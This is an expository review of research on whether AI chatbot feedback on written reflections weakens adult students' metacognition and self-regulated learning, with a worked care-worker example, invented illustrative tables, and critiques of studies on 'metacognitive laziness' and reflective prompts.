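# Does AI feedback that tells adult students how to reflect weaken their metacognition and self-regulation?

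## What AI feedback on reflection does, and why it might weaken self-regulation

In education, reflection means looking back on one's own work or thinking in order to learn from it. Universities and professional courses often set it as a written exercise, and a tutor or supervisor gives feedback. AI chatbots can now give that feedback. They can ask students how a piece of work went, tell them which parts to think about and, on request, write the reflection for them. Researchers disagree about the effect on students. Students who are often asked a good question may start asking it themselves, or they may never need to think of it because the AI always asks first.

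The companies that make the main chatbots have built such questions into their products. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that gives hints, guiding questions and prompts to self-reflect instead of outright answers. OpenAI designed it with college students in mind and listed developing metacognition among its aims, but students can turn it off mid-conversation. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Google was adding a similar tool to every Google Classroom. Anthropic offers users of its chatbot, Claude, a summary of their past activity with an occasional question, such as what they would want to keep doing themselves even if Claude were faster.

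Adults who use these tools include university students, people returning to study after years of work, professionals in training, and workers learning new duties in their current jobs. All of them have to direct much of their own learning. Zimmerman pointed out in *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner* (2002) that after school or college people must learn many important skills informally, as when a new salesperson watches proficient colleagues and practises alone. Someone who returns to study and works between shifts decides what to work on and when to stop, usually without a teacher present. In many jobs, they must also notice their own mistakes before they harm someone else.

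### Metacognition and the cycle of self-regulated learning

Metacognition is knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Monitoring means judging how well one understands something or how well a task is going, and control means acting on that judgement. A student who realises she has taken in nothing from a page and rereads it has done both. Either can fail without the other. She might notice the problem but read on anyway, or wrongly judge that she hasn't understood a page and reread it.

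Self-regulated learning is the wider activity in which a student sets goals, chooses strategies, monitors progress and adjusts. Slade, in *Can AI be a partner in fostering metacognition and self-regulated learning?*, describes it as building on metacognition. Zimmerman treated it as a set of processes that learners select and adapt for each task, rather than a mental ability or a single trait that people have or lack. He cited evidence that teachers can teach these processes. If people acquire them through instruction and practice, it is reasonable to ask what happens when AI carries them out instead.

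Zimmerman arranged the processes in a cycle of three phases, which an invented example can illustrate. A care worker has gone back to college to train as a nurse. At the end of a night shift in a care home, she hands six residents over to the day team but forgets to say that a doctor has stopped one man's tablets. A colleague notices before anyone gives the man a dose.

*Forethought* comes before the effort to learn or perform. It includes setting goals and planning a strategy, as well as motivating beliefs such as self-efficacy, the belief that one can do the task. For the care worker, forethought would have meant deciding beforehand to cover every change in medication and to work down the printed handover sheet.

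In the *performance* phase, the learner applies the chosen strategy and keeps her attention on it, which Zimmerman calls self-control, while also observing herself. The care worker might have noticed that she had begun to skip lines on the sheet because the day staff were late and everyone was in a hurry.

In the *self-reflection* phase that follows, the learner compares what she did with some standard, such as her own earlier performance, another person's, or an absolute requirement. She then decides what caused the result. Zimmerman thought this judgment mattered a good deal, because a person who blames a failure on fixed ability has little reason to try again, whereas one who blames a poor strategy can pick another. Her reaction may be defensive (she avoids giving handovers) or adaptive (she changes how she gives them). Her conclusions carry into the forethought phase of the next attempt,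 so the phases form a cycle.

Zimmerman supported the cycle by citing high correlations between learners' use of its three phases. These correlations fit the model but do not prove that one phase causes the next. He also wrote that novices, unlike experts, tend to skip careful forethought, set no specific goals, and judge themselves by comparison with other people. An adult who returns to college can be an expert at work and still be this kind of novice as a student.

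### Three AI responses to one reflection

The care worker's course requires a written reflection on an incident at work. In a short draft, she writes that the day staff arrived late, the handover was rushed, she forgot to mention the tablets, she felt awful, and she will be more careful next time. The reflection is thin because "more careful" isn't a specific strategy and the only cause she gives is other people's lateness. She pastes the draft into a chatbot and asks for feedback. Three possible replies follow.

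The chatbot might ask an open question, such as "Looking back, what do you make of what happened?" This is a generic prompt, which asks the learner to stop and think without saying what to think about.

The AI might instead give instructions: "Begin with what you knew when the handover started. Compare what you said with the handover sheet. Then name one cause that was in your control, and finish with one thing you will do differently on your next shift." This is a directed prompt, which tells the learner what to think about or how to think about it.

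Or it might write the piece: "I now recognise that under time pressure I relied on memory instead of the handover sheet. In future I will go through the sheet line by line and ask my colleague to repeat back any change in medication."

The replies divide the work of the cycle differently between the AI and the care worker.

| Step | Generic prompt | Directed prompt | Finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
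| Noticing that the draft needs another look | AI | AI | AI |
| Choosing a standard to compare with | Learner | AI | AI |
| Making the comparison | Learner | Learner | AI |
| Finding the cause | Learner | Learner, within limits the AI sets | AI |
| Planning the next handover | Learner | Learner, on the AI's instruction | AI |
| Checking the account against what really happened | Learner | Learner | Learner, if she bothers |
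| Giving the next handover | Learner | Learner | Learner |

Even the open question replaces some of the care worker's own monitoring, because it cues her to reflect and she doesn't have to judge for herself whether a second look is worthwhile. The directed prompt leaves her less to do, though she still has to remember and explain what happened. She may need the direction, since someone who does not know that handovers have a standard will not think to compare hers with one. The finished text reads better than anything she is likely to write at the end of a night shift, but the chatbot was not at the handover, so its statement that she relied on memory is a guess. Only she can say whether it is true, and the text gives her no particular reason to check.

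The last row is the same in every column. She will have to carry out the plan herself at the next handover, whoever wrote it. That handover takes place in a corridor, where she probably won't have a chatbot.

### Scaffolding and substitution

Scaffolding is temporary support that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010) reviewed a decade of research and identified three key characteristics: the teacher adjusts support to what the learner has just shown (contingency), reduces it as the learner becomes able to do without it (fading), and hands over control of the task (transfer of responsibility). The few studies of effectiveness it found suggested that scaffolding works, but researchers had trouble measuring scaffolding itself.

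"Scaffolding" is also used more loosely to mean any helpful structure. Science-Education-Research's *Scaffolding learning* quotes a stricter test from Taber (2018), who required that the learner should eventually succeed at the task unaided. A textbook chapter, *Scaffolding*, passes on two rules: help with the parts the learner cannot manage yet, and let them do as much as they can without help. If the care worker can describe what went wrong but cannot explain it, a reply that follows these rules would address the cause and leave her description alone.

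No single reply counts as scaffolding in the strict sense, because fading and transfer only show over a series of replies. If a student was coping, a directed prompt on her first reflection, a shorter one on her third and none by her sixth would be scaffolding. Giving her the same four instructions every week for a year would not be, however good they were. OpenAI's launch announcement for study mode uses the term in the loose sense, applying "scaffolded responses" to explanations laid out in easy-to-follow sections. The announcement does describe a form of contingency, since the tool asks questions to find the student's level, but it mentions no plan for withdrawing the prompts as the student improves. That leaves the student to decide when to turn study mode off.

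Substitution is help that does the mental work a task was meant to exercise, so whether help counts as substitution depends on the task's purpose. If the care worker only had to give her manager an incident report for the files, an AI draft that she checked for accuracy might save her half an hour. But her college wants her to practise reflecting, and the same draft would do the reflecting for her.

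Substitution is also narrower than cognitive offloading, which means handing any part of a mental task to an outside aid. The printed handover sheet is one such aid, and she would have done better to rely on it more. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) accept that offloading can support learning when it frees capacity for deeper reflection, but they object to AI that also takes over the reasoning.

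### The worry

AI feedback might weaken self-regulation in four steps. First, the AI supplies part of the cycle, such as the explanation of why the handover failed. Second, the care worker practises explaining less. Third, her skill at it fails to grow or, if she already had it, declines. Fourth, when something next goes wrong, she needs the AI more than before, and it supplies the explanation again.

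Zimmerman made much the same point about human teachers. He wrote that even if they could accommodate every student's limitations throughout the school day, their help could undermine the student's developing capability to self-regulate. Unlike a teacher with thirty students, a chatbot can come close to giving every student that much help.

The evidence for the chain is uneven. Nordqvist (2026), in *Is AI changing how students learn and think?*, reported that some students do seem to hand over goal setting and comprehension checks to AI, which researchers call metacognitive laziness. On the second step, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking in their coursework.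 Earlier experience with AI did not protect them. But the survey cannot show whether AI caused these differences, because students who dislike reflecting may be keener on AI.

The experimental evidence for the third step concerns performance, not reflection. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse at arithmetic and reading tasks after losing an AI they had used for about ten minutes. The last step, where weakened skill drives people back to the AI, has the least evidence. Favero and colleagues argue for a self-reinforcing cycle of harm, but they say the evidence for the link that closes it is weak. Their own data are 49 essays by students at three Swiss schools, with a median age of 17. In 39 of the essays, the student linked reliance on AI to reduced thinking, which is evidence only of what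 these teenagers believe.

Most of this work concerns AI that gives answers, but de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, doubts that a tool which only asks questions avoids the problem. De Jong writes about professionals who use AI to help them make decisions, and about prompts that designers add to keep them thinking. With repetition, such prompts may lose their effect, as security warnings do, because users learn to respond without engaging. People who reflect only when the system asks are also not necessarily learning to reflect without it, and may stop when the tool changes or disappears. If de Jong is right, the cue in the top row of the table matters as much as the content below it, and the generic prompt may still weaken self-regulation even though it leaves the care worker so much to do. De Jong treats this as an open question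 because most of the relevant experiments lasted a single session.

### The rival view

The opposing view is that AI prompts could teach self-regulation in the same way that other people do. Zimmerman held that learners can acquire every process of self-regulation from the instruction and example of parents, teachers, coaches and peers. He also held that self-regulated students seek help in order to improve, so he did not count asking for help as a failure of self-regulation. The chatbot might ask the care worker about controllable causes after one incident and again after the next. If answering gives her something to change, she might eventually ask herself the question before she opens the chatbot.

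Some older findings fit this account. Zimmerman noted that when researchers asked students to record some part of their studying, such as the assignments they had finished, the students often improved without further instruction. The outside request made students more aware of their own studying. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) cites research in which outside metacognitive support strengthened students' self-regulated learning with generative AI, and in which its absence was associated with worse learning outcomes. It also cites studies of tutoring software that found no significant benefit. Slade argues that no instructor can prompt every student in a large class to plan, monitor and reflect, and that AI could let students practise far more often than they do now.

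Many researchers think AI could both support and weaken students' self-regulation. *The Future of Feedback* (2026) says that AI scaffolds could support metacognition, but that students who rely on them too much may offload it. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of education researchers that handing metacognitive tasks to AI may streamline learning but reduce students' ownership of it, while AI feedback that builds students' competence can increase their agency.

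While the care worker is using the AI, the two views predict roughly the same improvement in her reflections. Their predictions differ for the next handover, when nobody prompts her. If she has picked up the habit, she will check the sheet and ask herself what she has left out, but if she was depending on the prompts for this, she will go back to relying on a colleague to notice.

The answer may differ among the three replies. A directed prompt lays out the steps of a reflection in an order that a learner could memorise and reuse, so it is the most likely of the three to serve as a model. An open question models little more than pausing, which may be enough for someone who already knows how to go on. The finished text shows the result but not the steps that led to it. A determined student might still study it to learn what a controllable cause looks like, as people learn from worked examples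 in mathematics, but she would have to choose to do so even though the assignment is already finished.

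## How a loss of self-regulation is defined and measured

The care worker forgot to mention the tablets before she had ever asked a chatbot for feedback. If she forgets something again after a term of AI feedback, she may be no worse at checking her own work than when the term began. To conclude that the AI weakened her self-regulation, a researcher would need to know how she regulated her work beforehand, how she does it now without help, and how similar students fared without the AI.

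### Four claims that need different evidence

People who worry about AI and metacognition make at least four claims, often together. The mildest is that students regulate less while the AI is present. A researcher can test this, sometimes in one session, by watching students do the same task with and without AI and counting how often they plan, check and revise. Even if the claim is true, it may not matter much, because a student who lets a chatbot check one draft may still be able to check the next alone.

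Another claim is that students fail to gain skill they would otherwise have gained. Testing this takes longer. Researchers randomly assign students to practise with or without AI for weeks or months, then test everyone without AI or prompts. A lower score in the AI group shows that practising with AI left those students less skilled than they would have been without it.

Erosion is a stronger claim, that students lose self-regulatory skill they already had. To show this loss, researchers need to test students without AI help both before they start using the AI and afterwards.

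A student depends on AI support if she performs worse without it, so measuring dependence requires testing the same students with and without the AI. A student who scores 60 alone and 80 with prompts depends on the prompts for 20 points. If she also scored 60 alone a year ago, her unaided performance has not declined. To show that she has become more dependent, the researcher would have to find that the gap between her two scores has widened, and rule out that this happened only because the AI improved.

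The aided and unaided tasks also have to be comparable, which they rarely are in ordinary courses. Aysa Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reanalysed the chatbot conversations and grades of 181 university students. The students scored substantially higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so Fan did not attribute the gap to AI.

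*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that heavy or unreflective AI use "erodes" self-monitoring and other metacognitive processes. It attributes this to instant, fluent answers, which remove the sense of difficulty that normally makes people check. That is a good reason to expect people to check less while they are using AI, but it leaves open whether they also check less when they later work without it, and the review does not separate the two claims.

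### The comparison that would show erosion

Psychologists have long distinguished performance (what someone does during a task, perhaps with help) from learning (a lasting change that the person can use independently). A student who crams the night before may pass the test and remember little a month later. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on AI in education for often conflating the two. It cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student learning but reported gains in academic performance, which probably reflect immediate success on the task.

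Aysa Fan turns the distinction into notation. K₀ stands for a person's unassisted capability before a period of AI use and K₁ for the same capability afterwards, and ΔK is the change, K₁ − K₀. For self-regulation, the effect of the AI is the change in the AI group minus the change in a control group:

(AI group after − AI group before) − (control group after − control group before)

Suppose two groups of students do a short task with no AI and no prompts, and graders mark out of 100 how well they set a goal, check their work against a standard and correct any problems they find. For the next term, both groups write the same weekly reflections, but only one group gets AI feedback on them. Both groups then take a second test of equal difficulty. This gives each group two scores, and all four must come from unaided tests. The numbers in the table are invented.

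| Invented case | AI group | Control group | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI group declines | 60 → 52 | 60 → 61 | −8 − 1 = −9 |
| Both improve, the AI group less | 60 → 64 | 60 → 70 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Both decline | 60 → 55 | 60 → 54 | −5 − (−6) = +1 |
| Both improve, the AI group more | 60 → 68 | 60 → 63 | 8 − 3 = +5 |

Only the top row shows erosion caused by the AI. When both groups improve but the AI group improves less, the difference of −6 means that students who used the AI missed out on six points of growth. On average, they still regulate themselves better than they did at the start of term, so it would be false to say that AI eroded their skills. A researcher who tested students only at the end would see 64 for the AI group and 70 for the other group, and could not tell whether the AI group had improved less or declined. The same final scores could occur if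 both groups began at 70 and the AI group lost six points.

The row in which both groups decline shows why the control group matters. The AI group's score dropped by five points, but the control group's dropped by about the same amount, perhaps because the second test took place during exam season.

Students' self-regulation without AI can change from week to week for no obvious reason. In *Self-Regulated Learning in Essay Writing*, Fernández-Nieto, Garcés and colleagues (2026) had pupils aged 12 to 15 at two Colombian schools write an essay from source texts without AI support, then another on a different topic a week later. Many changed their approach between the sessions. Some had written intensively while reading selectively in the first session, a strategy associated with better results, but none did so in the second. If the pupils had started using a chatbot between the sessions, a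 researcher without a control group might well have attributed these changes to it. Adults may be more consistent than young teenagers, but a study of whether AI feedback weakens self-regulation should still use several tasks before the feedback and several after it.

It also needs a lot of students. Suppose that scores on the invented test have a standard deviation of 10 points and that each student's two scores correlate at 0.6. With 30 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4.6 points either side of the measured difference. The interval would exclude zero if the measured difference were six points, but not if it were three. Aysa Fan recommends that studies of ordinary AI use plan for effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, or one to two points on this test, and estimates that detecting effects this small would take thousands of students.

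### The experiment that named metacognitive laziness

The term "metacognitive laziness" comes from an experiment that researchers now widely cite as evidence of harm. Yizhou Fan (not Aysa Fan), Tang and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, published in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. In the summer of 2023, they brought 117 university students into a laboratory, with an average age of about 22 and all speaking English as a second language. The students spent two hours reading about AI, differentiated teaching and scaffolding, and writing a short English essay on education in 2035. They had no special support at this stage.

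The students, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to four groups, then had an hour to revise. The control group got no extra support. The second group could chat with ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which had the reading material, the scoring rubric and the student's essay. The researchers instructed it to give advice but not write the essay. The third group chatted live with an experienced teacher of academic writing. The fourth could request feedback from checklist tools for grammar, academic style, originality and content. Some of these also ran on GPT models, so the experiment did not cleanly compare AI with no AI.

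| Support while revising | First draft, out of 25 | Average gain after revising | Transfer test, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 1.6 | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 13.5 | 3.6 | 78% |
| Human expert | 14.9 | 1.5 | 77% |
| Checklist tools | 14.4 | 1.4 | 78% |

The ChatGPT group improved its essays significantly more than each of the other three groups. It had started lowest, although the differences between first drafts were not statistically significant. Its final average was 17.1, compared with 16.3 for the control group. Some students got around the restriction on ChatGPT and pasted its example sentences into their essays.

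Within a day, the students took a multiple-choice test on AI in education, which they had also taken at the start, and a transfer test on AI in healthcare. The groups did not differ significantly in knowledge gain, transfer, or how much they said they had enjoyed the task, which the researchers used as a measure of intrinsic motivation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that, with 25 to 35 students in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in any of these.

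None of these results concerns metacognition. The evidence for laziness comes from trace data (logs of clicks, page views, mouse movements and keystrokes). The researchers used rules to identify learning processes in the logs. Opening the rubric, for example, counted as orientation (finding out what the task requires), and looking at the timer counted as monitoring. They then compared how often each process occurred and which processes tended to follow one another.

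The frequencies show little sign of laziness. During revision, the ChatGPT group did more orientation than the control group and about the same amount of planning and monitoring. Evaluation, or checking one's work, increased only in the checklist group.

Fan and colleagues based their case mainly on sequences of student activity. Students with ChatGPT tended to loop between their essay, the chatbot and evaluation. Control students more often went from the essay back to the readings or instructions, and those with a human expert moved more between orientation and evaluation. Fan and colleagues concluded that students with ChatGPT had come to rely on it to assess and refine their essays, and that they connected their own metacognitive processes less effectively to the task. They called this potential "metacognitive laziness". They wrote that ChatGPT "may" trigger it, and listed the lack of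 an established measure of it as a limitation of their study.

Their coding rules weaken the inference. The rules counted a student's move from her essay to the checklist tools as evaluation, but counted a move from her essay to ChatGPT as "other". A student who asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph met the rubric was at least trying to evaluate her work, but the coded traces showed only that she had opened the chat. The checklist group's extra evaluation is therefore partly a product of the rules.

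Later summaries overstate the findings. Aysa Fan describes reduced self-monitoring in the ChatGPT group, but the frequency of monitoring did not differ between groups. Yan and colleagues write that students offloaded tasks such as reviewing the criteria, but the ChatGPT group opened the instructions and rubric more than the control group did. They add that this offloading undermines key self-regulation skills, a claim the experiment did not test.

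The experiment by Fan and colleagues came closer to testing for a loss of self-regulation than a single session usually does. The first two hours gave them a record of unaided regulation in every group, and the groups barely differed. But there was no third stage in which everyone wrote and revised another essay without support. With that stage, they could have subtracted the control group's change in unaided regulation from the ChatGPT group's. The knowledge tests cannot replace it, because they covered such things as what artificial general intelligence is, rather than how students regulated their work. Even with a third stage, an hour of ChatGPT is very little time to lose a skill that students have built up over years. The experiment is fairly weak evidence that students regulate differently while they have the AI.

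Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, argues that single tasks designed by researchers cannot adequately capture metacognitive laziness or the atrophy of skills, and that only longitudinal studies can. Carrigan is right about atrophy, but a designed task works well for finding out what students do while they have a chatbot open, provided that the researchers can interpret what they record.

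### Traces, thinking aloud and questionnaires

Software can collect traces from thousands of students at once while they work, without interrupting them or relying on their memory. But researchers have to infer why a student clicked. Under the rules in the ChatGPT experiment, moving between the instructions and the planning tool counted as planning in the first 15 minutes and as monitoring after that.

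Fan, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of these rules in *Towards investigating the validity of measurement of self-regulated learning*. They had 44 learners think aloud while studying for 45 minutes, then compared the process the rules inferred at each moment with the one human coders identified from what the learners said. In the 32 learners whose data they used to improve the rules, the rules and coders agreed for a median of 39% of the time before the improvements and 54% after. In the other 12, agreement rose from 35% to 55%.

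Some of the mismatches came from errors in the original rules, which treated highlighting a text as organising ideas when most learners who highlighted were only reading. Other mismatches were harder to settle, such as glances at the timer. Most of these coincided with talk about reading or writing, but the researchers kept counting them as monitoring because people can check the time without mentioning it.

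Evaluation matters a great deal to the argument about laziness, but the improved rules detected it poorly. They kept only one pattern as a sign of evaluation, in which a learner went from irrelevant reading to the instructions or rubric and then to relevant reading. Only about 16% of the instances of that pattern coincided with speech that the coders had classed as evaluation. Inferences about sequences of processes are even less certain. Yu, Halpin and colleagues, who recorded 49 undergraduates thinking aloud during a maths task, note that few researchers have validated them. Fan and colleagues relied on sequences for their main evidence of laziness.

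Recordings of students thinking aloud can show why they clicked on something. According to Fan, van der Graaf and colleagues, they also predict achievement better than questionnaires do. However, thinking aloud is hard to arrange in a real course, and trained coders need a long time to code the recordings. It may also change what it measures, as the self-recording that Zimmerman described did. That would be a serious flaw in a study of whether students still reflect without prompts.

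Self-report inventories require far fewer resources. They ask students to rate statements about how they usually plan, monitor and evaluate. They can therefore cover months of study and include intentions that leave no trace, but students need good metacognition to report on it accurately. Someone who rarely notices her own mistakes may sincerely report that she checks her work well. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) makes this limitation explicit by defining metacognitive awareness as students' perceived understanding of their own cognitive processes.

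*Evaluating Metacognitive Self-reports* (Craig, Hale and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on self-report inventories of metacognition. The inventories give a useful overview of two broad factors, metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive regulation, but these factors do not relate adequately to metacognitive behaviour. Narrower subscales correlated strongly with performance on metacognitive tasks. A fall in students' overall scores after a term with AI would therefore be poor evidence that they were regulating their learning less. They might only be rating themselves more modestly after reading the chatbot's polished reflections.

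### A questionnaire for metacognitive laziness

Dizon, Mendoza and colleagues developed the Metacognitive Laziness Scale, an inventory specific to AI use, and published it in the *ECNU Review of Education* in May 2026. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* explains that they adapted its six items from an older measure of work avoidance. An item about choosing easy options in school became one about choosing AI for assignments "so I don't have to think too hard". They gave the scale to 144 undergraduates in nursing, medicine, pharmacy and three other fields at a Hong Kong university, after a three-week simulation course in which students of different health professions worked together.

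The results suggest that the six items measure one thing. Students who agreed with one item tended to agree with the rest, giving an internal consistency of 0.95 out of 1. A statistical model with one underlying trait fitted the answers well on most indices. However, the researchers first had to allow for extra overlap among three items, and one index of misfit stayed above the usual limit. Students with higher scores reported more disaffection with the course, such as feeling bored or only pretending to work, with correlations of about 0.5. Scores had no meaningful relationship with how engaged students said they were.

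That makes the scale a promising measure of how far students say they use AI to avoid effort, but it does not establish that they have lost any skill or that AI is the cause. AlphaGalileo reports the researchers' caution that students who already tend to avoid effort may be more inclined to use AI in this way. The researchers did not compare the scores with traces or with unaided tests. The laziness and disaffection scores came from the same survey, so students who were more willing to admit to slacking could have scored high on both.

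The scale might give a high score to an experienced nurse who can evaluate her own writing well but lets a chatbot do it to save time, and a low score to a student who cannot judge her work and has never noticed that the chatbot does it for her. Giving the scale before and after a term of AI feedback would not help either, because the erosion comparison needs a control group, and students who do not use AI for their assignments cannot sensibly answer questions about why they use it.

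### Unaided tests of regulation

An unaided test comes closest to measuring a loss of self-regulation, but most unaided tests in AI research measure what people know or can do once the AI is taken away. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants finished a work task with or without AI. Then, without AI, they had to explain the root cause of the problem as if to their boss and answer two multiple-choice questions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) covers experiments with unaided tests of school or university subjects, including a maths exam for 839 Turkish high school students. Students could pass such tests without planning or checking anything, or fail them despite regulating themselves well because the subject is new to them.

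A test of regulation would need a task on which checking makes a visible difference. A tester could give the care worker a set of patient notes and a handover sheet that leaves out two changes in medication, then ask her to get the sheet ready for the day team without AI. The tester would record whether she compared the sheet with the notes, whether she found the omissions and what she did about them.

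Asking a student to review a sheet for mistakes tests whether she can check it. To test whether she checks without a cue, the instructions must not mention mistakes. After a term of directed prompts, she might still review a sheet thoroughly when asked but be less likely to think of doing so herself, and only the uncued test would detect that.

Yan and colleagues call for tests of retention and transfer. Aysa Fan similarly requires such research to use unassisted, delayed tests that include problems new to the student. The care worker might take the test some weeks after her last AI feedback, and the notes in it should not closely resemble the incidents she has reflected on.

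These tests take a lot of work to write and mark, and they work less well when repeated, because a student who knows that the sheets contain omissions will look for them. The control group must therefore take the same number of tests. A poor result may also mean that the student was tired or did not care about an exercise with imaginary patients. The tester could measure calibration, the match between confidence and actual performance, by asking how confident she is that the sheet is complete. The tester must ask this after she has handed the sheet in, because the question might prompt her to check it.

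## Prompts that tell learners when and how to reflect

A question that reminds the care worker to check her sheet would spoil the handover test, but it may be useful while she is still learning. Suppose her college sets the same task as a practice exercise on a computer. She types up a handover sheet from a set of patient notes, and just before she submits it, a message appears: "Compare your sheet with the notes. Have you included every change in medication?" She looks again, sees that she left out a doctor's decision to stop one patient's tablets, and adds it.

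### How a reflective prompt works

The message first interrupts her, because she would otherwise have submitted the sheet. The interruption fails if she closes the message without reading it, as people do with cookie notices. If the message appears when she is halfway through the notes, she may lose her place and learn to ignore the next one.

It then directs her attention to the notes and to changes in medication. A vaguer message, such as "Take a moment to reflect on your work", would leave her to decide where to look, and she might just correct her spelling. But a specific message can point to the wrong place. If she had forgotten an allergy instead, she would check the medication, find nothing missing, and perhaps feel more confident in the sheet.

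Next she has to make a judgement. The quickest answer to "Have you included every change?" is yes, and she can give it without looking. *Reflecting in the Reflection* (Holub, Ryymin and Alves, 2026) warns that poorly designed reflection questions can lead to superficial answers. In the study, one AI model drafted reflection questions for a school computing course while a second model coached it. The coached questions were rated deeper and more relevant, but the rater was a third AI model, so the ratings are weak evidence of how hard a student would think before answering.

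Finally, she has to act on her judgement. She might notice the missing tablets but leave them out because the class is about to end. A teacher who saw only the finished sheet could not tell whether she had ignored the message, misunderstood it, answered carelessly or run out of time. Even if she corrects this sheet, she may or may not compare the next one with the notes when no message appears.

### Prompts before AI chatbots

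Researchers were adding prompts to learning software long before ChatGPT. *Using Metacognitive Prompts to Promote Self-Regulated Learning and Academic Performance* (Guo, 2021) presented early results from a meta-analysis of metacognitive prompts in computer-based learning. Prompts improved self-regulation by 0.38 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.50) and performance by 0.45 (0.24 to 0.65). The full analysis, published in the *Journal of Computer Assisted Learning* in 2022, covered 45 experiments with 2,783 participants. *Metakognitive Leitfragen in Digitalen Lernumgebungen*, a German summary of the analysis by Russ, Karl and colleagues, reports that about 66% of learners with prompts learned more than the average learner without them. That corresponds to about 0.4 standard deviations; with no effect, the figure would be 50%. Only 21% of the participants were school pupils.

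Guo also found that prompts tied to the task at hand worked better than broad ones, and that prompts adapted to the learner worked better than uniform ones. Adding feedback, for example on how well a learner's strategies were working, helped further.

A broader meta-analysis is less encouraging about adults at work. TUM's *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning* summarises this analysis, in which Thomann and Deutscher (2025) combined 68 experiments from 1999 to 2022. The prompts included hints and feedback as well as questions. The average effect on learning was 0.39 standard deviations, or 0.22 after they corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour experiments that worked). Guo had judged such bias unlikely. Before correction, the effect was 0.32 for university students but only 0.07 for working adults, which is less than one point on a test with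 a standard deviation of 10 points. Working adults may already check their work without prompting, or may be too busy to answer. The figure might also rest on few studies.

The same analysis, the University of Göttingen's *Scaffolding through prompts in digital learning*, reports that personalised prompts were almost twice as effective, and that most of the software in these experiments could personalise only by following fixed rules. This favours AI, because a chatbot can read the student's draft and tailor its prompts to it.

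Prompts often have their clearest effect on the activity they ask for. *Supporting Self-Regulated Learning in Distance Learning Contexts at Higher Education Level*, a review, lists effects of about 0.85 standard deviations on orientation and on planning and goal setting, though the confidence intervals run from about 0.2 to 1.5. Effects on learning can be harder to find. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols* describes three experiments from Bannert's research on university students learning from linked web pages. Students with prompts engaged in more metacognitive activity, but their learning improved significantly only on transfer tests, and only in two of the experiments.

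The distinction between generic and directed prompts comes from Davis, who studied school science classes. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. A generic prompt might be the unfinished sentence "As of now, we are thinking of...", while a directed one might ask students which parts of a project they wish they had spent more time on.

Davis (2003) gave 178 middle school students either generic or directed reflection prompts during a complex science project. All the students also received the same prompts about completing the project, so the groups differed only in how much direction they got for their reflection. Students with generic prompts developed a more coherent understanding of the science, and this was also true among students with some autonomy. Those with directed prompts reflected unproductively more often, and students who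 reflected poorly did worse on the project.

This may not contradict Guo's finding that specific prompts work better, because a prompt can be specific to the task without telling students how to reflect on it, and Davis's students were much younger than most of Guo's participants. A directed prompt written in advance can help only with difficulties its writer foresaw. A student who has no trouble with the part it covers must still write something, probably something empty.

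AI could avoid that problem by reading the draft first and asking only about real weaknesses. But the more closely a directed prompt fits a draft, the more of the monitoring the AI has already done. To ask the care worker about the one medication change she forgot, for example, the AI must first find the omission.

### Directive, metacognitive and hybrid comments

*Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of such AI comments. It followed 329 University of Queensland students, with an average age of 21, through a 12-week course in design and programming. In each of three rounds, every student wrote a study resource for classmates, usually something like a multiple-choice question with explanations of the answers. An AI commented on the draft, and the student could then revise it, rate their confidence in it and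 submit it.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive one kind of comment for the whole term. Directive comments specified what to change, often with replacement wording. Metacognitive comments prompted students to consider aspects of the draft, and hybrid comments combined the two approaches. All three began with the same kind of summary and praise, so they differed only in their suggestions for improvement.

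| | Directive | Metacognitive | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of suggestions | 83 words | 97 words | 134 words |
| Drafts revised after feedback | 21.1% | 12.1% | 27.5% |
| Median time from feedback to submission | 79 seconds | 62 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Median confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimated quality, out of 5 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.75 |

Students who received metacognitive comments revised significantly less often than those who received directive or hybrid comments. The hybrid group revised most, but not significantly more than the directive group. The hybrid comments were over a third longer than the metacognitive ones, so students who received them may have revised more simply because they had more suggestions to choose from. The groups did not differ significantly in time, confidence or quality.

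Most students in every group left their drafts unchanged. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that those who received metacognitive comments may have thought carefully and decided to keep their drafts, or that the comments overloaded them. Careful thought is doubtful because half of the submissions in that group came within 62 seconds of the feedback, enough time to read the comments but not much to reconsider a question and its four answers. But the students who revised more did not end up with better resources. Many drafts were already good, and the researchers counted any edit as a revision, however small.

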